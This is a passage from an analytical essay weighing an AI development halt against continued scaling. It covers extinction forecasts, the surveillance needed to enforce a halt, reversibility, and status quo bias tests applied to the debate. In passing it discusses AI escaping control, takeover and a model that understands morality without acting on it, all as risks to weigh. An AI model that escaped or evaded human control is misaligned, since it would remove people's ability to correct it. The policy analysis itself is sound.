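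Engineered pandemics have no record. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives yearly risks from people's forecasts. It assumes that such a pandemic cannot yet cause extinction but will later be able to. Once that happens, the forecasts of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) imply a 0.00016% chance of extinction a year, and those of experts in the field imply 0.02286%, more than 140 times as much. The lower figure is well below the 1-in-87,000 limit on natural risk, while the higher one is over three times the 1-in-14,000 limit. The past may also be a poor guide to the future. *Extinction of the human species* argues that further technological breakthroughs will probably allow weapons more devastating than nuclear bombs.

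A halted world would therefore face catastrophic risks that nobody can quantify. But premise 2 is that halting *creates* such a risk, and whether it does depends on the baseline. A halt adds nothing to the danger from existing nuclear weapons if the baseline is the present state, but if the baseline is continued AI development, the halt is responsible for any disaster that more capable AI would have prevented. Holding it responsible requires a forecast that AI would make the world safer from war and disease. AI might do the opposite, for example by helping more people design a pathogen.

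### Premise 2: the dangers of enforcing a halt

Enforcing a halt would create a new danger relative to either baseline, because nobody polices the world's computing now or is about to start. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that sustaining a halt for more than a few decades would probably require governments to build a global police state.

He argues first that countries would be tempted to cheat. A country that built advanced AI while the others abstained might become richer than all of them combined within a decade. Governments have not managed to get rid of tax havens, although a country gains much less from being one. A halt that held would therefore need something like a world government, and creating one could mean war with countries that refused to join.

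Meanwhile, training the AI that governments were trying to prevent would become cheaper. Barnett cites an estimate implying that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, roughly the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. That much computing cost around $1 million when he wrote. Even if a ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000%, he thought a decade of hardware progress might cancel the increase. Authorities that began by inspecting data centres would end up monitoring ordinary computers and suppressing scientific papers describing more efficient methods.

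Barnett was undecided about a brief pause, but he warned that it might not stay brief. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. Other moratoriums ended quickly, including one in 1974 on research that combined DNA from different organisms. A pause on AI could be harder to lift because proving a model safe is difficult and capabilities might jump suddenly. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

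Barnett also expected the damage to outlast the halt. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and people who had lived under a worldwide surveillance regime might likewise keep its habits. If the regime were stable enough, its citizens could come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and never lift the halt, though he didn't think this particularly plausible.

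One critic replied that countries would abandon a pause long before they accepted total surveillance, so a pause would add very little to the risk of tyranny. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century. The critic may well be right about how democracies would behave. But a pause that countries would abandon so readily won't last for decades, which is a problem for anyone who thinks it needs to.

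Barnett's argument is a chain of forecasts, and he admitted that its conclusion was uncertain. But an advocate of a halt who relies on premise 1 wants to stop AI because nobody can rule out disaster, and so can't dismiss global tyranny as unproven. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for a halt with no end date, and changing the baseline from the present state to the present course doesn't weaken it. It is much less plausible for a two-year pause that inspectors could enforce at the largest data centres. Such a pause could still cause a conflict, but it would end before computers became cheap enough to make total surveillance necessary.

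### Premise 3: whether people could undo a mistake

Premise 3 looks the easiest to attack, since halting and continuing differ in so many ways. Of these differences, advocates of a halt are most likely to mention that governments can lift a halt, whereas nobody can undo extinction.

The claim that a halt can be undone but a loss of control over AI cannot compares a decision to halt with the worst result of a decision to continue. Developers can also stop a training run and delete the model, and a nuclear war over enforcing a halt would be as hard to undo as a loss of control over AI. A fair comparison would be between how likely each decision is to do permanent damage before anyone can reverse it.

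Suppose that halting and continuing are equally likely to be the wrong choice. If people would correct nine out of ten mistaken halts in time, but only five out of ten mistaken decisions to continue, then continuing is five times as likely as halting to end in a permanent mistake. If the halt depended on a surveillance state that gave up its powers only three times in ten, halting would be more likely to end in a permanent mistake.

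A short or moderately long halt probably has the advantage. Surveillance would grow over years, partly in public view, and voters or dissenting countries would have many chances to resist it. An AI system that escaped control might leave no time to resist. The advantage shrinks as the halt gets longer and the authorities get stronger. The comparison should also include people who, during a halt, would die of diseases that AI might have cured, because those deaths are also irreversible.

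Some AI disasters might also develop slowly. Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, and accumulative ones. An accumulative risk grows as governments, armies and businesses come to depend on connected AI systems, until a shock brings many of them down together. Vredenburgh compares this to the way banks gradually become fragile before a financial crisis without anyone correcting it. People would have years to reverse the damage but might not notice it. Halting training would only partly help, because organisations would keep installing existing models in more places.

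The argument from reversibility doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, because whether people could recover from a war, a tyranny or an AI takeover is determined by what those events would be like, whichever option we call the default.

### Premise 3: which danger has more evidence behind it

The strong precautionary principle treats all plausible dangers alike, but a more discriminating rule could give more weight to the danger with better evidence. The evidence for the two dangers differs in kind. History shows that totalitarian governments can arise and kill millions of people, but none has ruled the world, and Barnett doesn't point to one that grew out of limits on a technology. Researchers can test AI models directly, but the claim that abilities such as hacking could lead to human extinction still rests on argument.

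Alexander's comparison with earlier human species gives that argument some support. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. But natural selection shaped all of those species to compete for food and territory, whereas developers try to train AI models to be helpful. Barnett emphasized this difference in 2023, observing that GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult does. An advocate of a halt can answer that a model may understand morality without acting on it, particularly in situations unlike those in its training.

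It isn't obvious which danger has the better evidence, but someone who reaches a view on this has escaped the deadlock. People can often rank two risks that they can't measure. A walker, for example, can judge one icy path more dangerous than another without having a probability for either. A ranking is enough to choose between two options. But someone who relies on one gives up premise 1 as a complete argument, because they now object to the greater risk rather than to every risk that lacks a number.

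This reply holds whichever option is the baseline, as long as people require the same standard of evidence for both. If they require no evidence for the baseline, the conclusion again depends on which option they chose as the baseline.

### Premise 3: whether the remedy is as dangerous as the threat

A precautionary rule can also forbid precautions that are as dangerous as the threat. The European Commission adopted a mild version of this restriction in 2000. Under its guidance, which Sunstein mostly praises, officials should keep precautions in proportion to the protection they want and examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

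With such a condition, a halt that could end in disaster is intolerable only if its dangers are as great as those it would prevent. People can also distinguish between halts, so a two-year pause with inspections might pass while a permanent ban that governments enforce by war might fail. Sunstein similarly recommends matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls.

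Sunstein objects that a principle amended in this way is "much less distinctive" and comes to resemble an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. He is right, but advocates of a halt could accept this, because the weighing might come out in their favour. They would have to give up the claim that they can decide without estimating anything, since judging whether a remedy is as dangerous as a threat requires some idea of how dangerous each is.

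The result of applying the condition can also change with the baseline, because people must first say which option is the threat and which is the remedy. If AI is the threat, a halt is the remedy and must be less dangerous than AI. In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, disease and the world's other dangers are the threat, and superintelligence is the remedy that must be less dangerous. People who can tell which course is more dangerous overall should reach the same answer under either description. But if they can't tell, they can't show that either remedy meets the condition. They would then reject the halt under the first description and let developers continue, but reject superintelligence under the second and keep the halt in place.

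## Testing a preference for the default

When people can't tell whether halting or continuing AI is more dangerous, they may favour whichever option they regard as the default. They may have a good reason, such as the difficulty of changing course, or they may just be attached to what they have. Status quo bias is preferring an option because it is the existing one rather than for its merits. Psychologists test for it by telling different groups of people that different options are the existing one, then comparing the groups' choices. Philosophers have proposed a similar test that people can apply to their own opinions.

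### Experiments on the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read that they had inherited cash and could choose among four investments. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Among students who inherited cash, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share was 47% among those whose money was already in municipal bonds and 21% among those whose money was in something else. The groups were small, but 46 of the 66 options on the questionnaire showed the same pattern.

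Averaged over all the questions, an option's share of the choices was about

17% + 0.83 × (its share when there was no default)

if it was the default, and 0.83 times that share if another option was. An option that half the students would choose with no default would therefore get about 59% as the default, and its rival 41%.

One question asked students to decide how much water a town and its farmers should each get during a drought. Because it asked for a quantity, it is more like the dispute over how fast AI should develop. The students' answers depended partly on the existing allocation. Those who read that the last official had given the town 100,000 acre-feet chose 153,000 on average, while those who read that he had given it 300,000 chose 200,000.

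Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real decisions about health insurance at Harvard. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the university's traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of those who had enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Fewer than 4% of employees changed plans in a typical year. Some of those who stayed may have had a good reason, such as keeping their doctor. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original questions with 311 people in one experiment and 316 in another, and found strong support for the bias in three of the four questions.

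### Attachment to inaction

In most of these cases, people could keep the status quo by doing nothing, so they may have preferred inaction to action rather than the old option to the new one. Omission bias is judging harm from action as worse than equal or greater harm from inaction. In earlier research, many people would not vaccinate a child against a disease that killed 10 in 10,000 if the vaccine killed 5 in 10,000.

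Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two preferences by describing changes that would happen unless someone objected. In one story, Frank's investment manager offers to switch his shares, Frank doesn't object, and he loses money as a result. Henry objects, keeps his old shares, and loses the same amount as a result. Twenty students read this and four similar stories. Fourteen usually thought the person who had acted to keep things the same would feel worse, and four usually thought the opposite.

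In another experiment, 50 students chose between pairs of student loans, insurance policies and similar options. They made each choice several times, while Ritov and Baron varied which option was the status quo and which would result from doing nothing. When a student's choice depended on what inaction would lead to, it favoured inaction 72% of the time. When it depended on which option was the status quo, it favoured the status quo only 51% of the time, about the level of chance. The status quo did have some appeal when both options required action, where the corresponding figure was 62%.

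A final experiment, with 25 students, tested the two biases against each other. Students who preferred the existing option did not object to losing it 27% of the time, while students who preferred the new option objected to getting it 10% of the time. Baron and Ritov later found in *Reference points and omission bias* that people always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that did.

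These were small studies of imaginary choices, but they suggest that people may disagree about AI partly because some imagine themselves as the regulator and others as the developer. A government deciding whether to halt AI is in Henry's position, because it would have to act to keep AI as it is. Omission bias would lead officials to let scaling continue, even if they were attached to the present world. A developer has to act to train a more capable model, so omission bias would favour stopping.

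Ritov and Baron suggest requiring a decision either way. Someone could imagine two documents, one authorising the next generation of training runs and the other forbidding it, and ask which they would sign if they had to sign one. A real legislature can always fail to decide, but the exercise may show whether someone has an opinion about AI or is just reluctant to intervene.

### Losses, gains and the wording of surveys

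Psychologists often explain status quo bias by loss aversion, since changing course usually brings losses as well as gains. But the same outcome can count as a loss or a gain depending on how it is described. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) recounts an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% of respondents preferred a programme that would "save" 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Only 22% chose the first programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would "die".

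Someone describing a halt can likewise say either that people would die of diseases during it or that AI might have saved them. Ritov and Baron think loss aversion could explain their results, but only if people measure losses from what would happen if they did nothing rather than from the status quo.

Experiments that vary the description of an AI pause are hard to find. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how strongly they supported or opposed government regulation that slows AI down, and whether they supported bans on smarter-than-human AI. Its statements on slowing AI all present the slowdown as an action by campaigners or governments, which makes continued development the unstated default. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) studied the effect of wording, but its questions covered topics such as responsibility for harm,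 loss of control and jobs, not a pause.

Researchers could test this directly by telling one group that scaling will continue unless governments stop it, and another that a halt will continue unless governments lift it. If Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula held for AI, an evenly divided public would support a halt by 59% to 41% when the halt was the default, and oppose it by the same margin when scaling was the default. Opinions on AI may be firmer than opinions on imaginary budgets, so the effect could be smaller. Even so, a narrow majority in a single poll is weak evidence of what people would think without a default.

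### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test for people who think it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent, even by a safe method. They ask these people whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Most would say no, which commits them to believing that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. They then have to explain why, and if they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

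The burden falls on them because most values of a quantity are not the best one nearby. Let V(p) be how well things go when some quantity has the value p. For a small change d,

V(p + d) − V(p) ≈ V′(p) × d

where V′(p) is the slope of V at p. Unless the slope is zero, a small change in one direction improves things. It would be a coincidence if the slope happened to be zero at the present value.

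Sometimes there is a reason to expect the default to be a good one. For example, evolution may have given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. Nothing comparable has adjusted the pace of AI to suit humanity. Companies develop models as fast as their money and chips allow, and they speed up when a rival gets ahead.

Suppose someone opposes slowing frontier AI by 10%. If they would like to speed it up by 10%, they pass the test, because they have no special attachment to the present pace. If they would oppose that too, they have to explain why the present pace is about right. Someone who wants a halt also passes, since they think slower is better and faster is worse. The test can expose someone who is comfortable with the present pace for no good reason, but it can't settle an argument between someone who wants AI to go as fast as possible and someone who wants it to stop.

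The reversal test is also less reliable for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Suppose the present pace is 10, the best pace is 12, and the harm from any other pace is the square of its distance from 12. The harm is 4 at the present pace, 49 at half that pace and 64 at double. Someone would be right to reject both halving and doubling, even though a pace of 11 would reduce the harm to 1. A halt is the largest slowdown possible, so someone can oppose both a halt and a great acceleration without being biased. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

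### A pace that is already changing

People who want to keep AI's progress as it is have to say which part of it should stay the same. Suppose that a measure of AI's abilities rises by 10 points this year and that the yearly gain is itself growing by 2 points a year. After five years, the total gain would be:

| What stays the same | Total gain |
|---|---|
| The level of ability | 0 points |
| The yearly gain | 50 points |
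| The present course | 70 points |

Someone who wants to keep today's pace should therefore support slowing AI down compared with its present course, because on that course the yearly gain reaches 18 points by the fifth year, almost double today's.

The choice of measure matters too. If developers triple the size of their largest training run every year, the growth rate is constant. But if the largest run starts at 1 unit, its size increases by 2 units in the first year, 6 in the second and 18 in the third. People can truthfully call this pace either steady or rapidly increasing.

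The reversal test therefore needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change who is suspected of favoring the default. If the quantity tested is the pace of AI development, an advocate of a halt passes, because they want to reduce it. But if the quantity is the level of AI ability, an advocate of a halt who would keep existing models in use opposes both raising and lowering it, and has to explain why today's level is best. Barnett and Scher have less to explain, because they would also restrict the deployment of dangerous models.

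An advocate of halting could reasonably reply that people have experience with today's models and none with more capable ones. Bostrom and Ord accept that people may refuse a change if the possible losses are much greater than the possible gains. But advocates could have given the same reply at every earlier stage. Someone who wanted to stop at GPT-4 in 2023 and would now stop at today's models, without going back to GPT-4, has moved their preferred level along with the status quo. They may have status quo bias, or they may have learned from three years of use that the newer models are tolerable. To check, they could imagine that developers had released the next generation last year. If they would want to stop there and not withdraw it, they should ask what they would have learned in that year to justify the change.

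### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test for people who defend the status quo by pointing to the costs or risks of change. In their example, a chemical accidentally gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy raises people's intelligence just enough to make up for it. Most people would accept the therapy. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the accident. It would be absurd to add poison to the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that raising intelligence would probably have been good even without the accident, because the result is the same.

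The example combines two meanings of "status quo". People who take the therapy keep intelligence at its existing level, as with a present-state baseline, while those who let the chemical disappear let events take their course, as with a present-course baseline. Someone who follows the status quo in both senses ends up accepting the change they first rejected.

For AI, suppose a long chip shortage halves the pace of development from 10 to 5. Governments could restore it by funding research into better algorithms that doubles whatever pace the chips allow. If the shortage then ends, the pace will rise to 20 unless governments cancel the research. Anyone who would start the research during the shortage and continue it afterwards has some reason to support it today, when there is no shortage.

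Suppose instead that the shock is a discovery that doubles the pace to 20, and governments limit training to bring it back to 10. Once developers exhaust the discovery, the pace will fall to 5 unless governments lift the limits. Anyone who would impose the limits and then keep them has some reason to support such limits today.

Other people would cancel the research in the first case and lift the limits in the second. They consistently want a pace of 10, but they still have to explain why 10 is best. Someone else might do nothing, accepting a pace of 5 after the shortage, 20 after the discovery and 10 if neither happened. The best pace is unlikely to match the actual pace in all three cases. This person may have omission bias, or may believe that government intervention does more harm than any of these paces would.

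A shortage would slow AI without inspectors, bans or threats of war, so it also helps separate opposition to slower AI from opposition to the means of slowing it. Someone who would welcome the shortage but opposes a halt objects to enforcement, and should be open to milder ways of slowing AI. Someone who would regret the shortage as much as a halt objects to slower AI itself, perhaps because it would delay new medicines. Bostrom and Ord's tests concern only consequences, so they can't show bias in someone who opposes a halt because it is coercive.

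The double reversal test is weaker for AI than for intelligence. Poisoning people is repellent whatever it does to their average intelligence, but cancelling a research programme is an ordinary political decision. A chip shortage would also have different effects from a halt, because it would make existing models more expensive to run, while a halt would leave the chips available for them.

### Reasons to keep what exists

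Transition costs can justify keeping something that isn't the best. The United States might be better off with metric units but still be right not to switch. Bostrom and Ord reply that such costs usually come once, while the benefits of a better arrangement last. That reply applies poorly to a faster pace of AI development, which would make people adapt to new systems more often for as long as it continued. But this supports a slower pace rather than the present one. The costs of slowing down would come mostly at the start, when investors in data centres lost money.

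Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, imagines a genie that could switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, with every driver waking up used to it. Many people would then see no reason to stay on the left. The same exercise could show how much of someone's preference for AI's present pace comes from the cost of changing it. If they would still refuse when a genie could change the pace without ruining any company or worker, they need a reason other than that cost to prefer the present pace.

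People's plans are a reason to change the pace of AI gradually, but not to keep any particular pace. After ten years of a chip shortage, people would have planned their lives around slower AI, and restoring the old pace would upset those plans.

Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, doubts that people should try to remove status quo bias at all, because such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be true of familiar dangers, but it is little help with AI, since some people want to preserve the world as it is and others the progress they have come to expect.

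Nebel discusses a deeper defence of the status quo from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who holds that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. Nebel illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. The new children don't make up for the deaths of the first. If Cohen is right, preferring the status quo is sometimes rational. Nebel thinks this gives opponents of enhancing intelligence a partial answer to the reversal test, because raising or lowering intelligence might damage existing ways of life. The answer is only partial because the benefits of enhancement could still outweigh that damage.

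The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* rejects Cohen's principle as status quo bias turned into a theory. If that is right, anyone who uses the principle to answer a charge of status quo bias is arguing in a circle. But love for a particular person works in much the same way, and few people would call it a mistake. Bostrom and Ord allow that someone who won't swap a mug they have just received may have grown fond of it, but add that fondness is not enough when judging what would be best for everyone.

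Cohen's principle gives people a reason to reject Matthew Barnett's suggestion that digital minds could take humanity's place. They can object to the replacement even if the digital minds would be just as valuable, as a parent would object to exchanging a child for an equally good one. But the principle doesn't clearly support a halt. The people who would die of disease during a halt are irreplaceable too, and Bostrom's case for superintelligence is largely about saving them. The principle also doesn't protect a pace of development, because people don't cherish a pace for its own sake. It protects particular people, communities and institutions, so whether it favors halting or continuing depends on which would destroy fewer of them.
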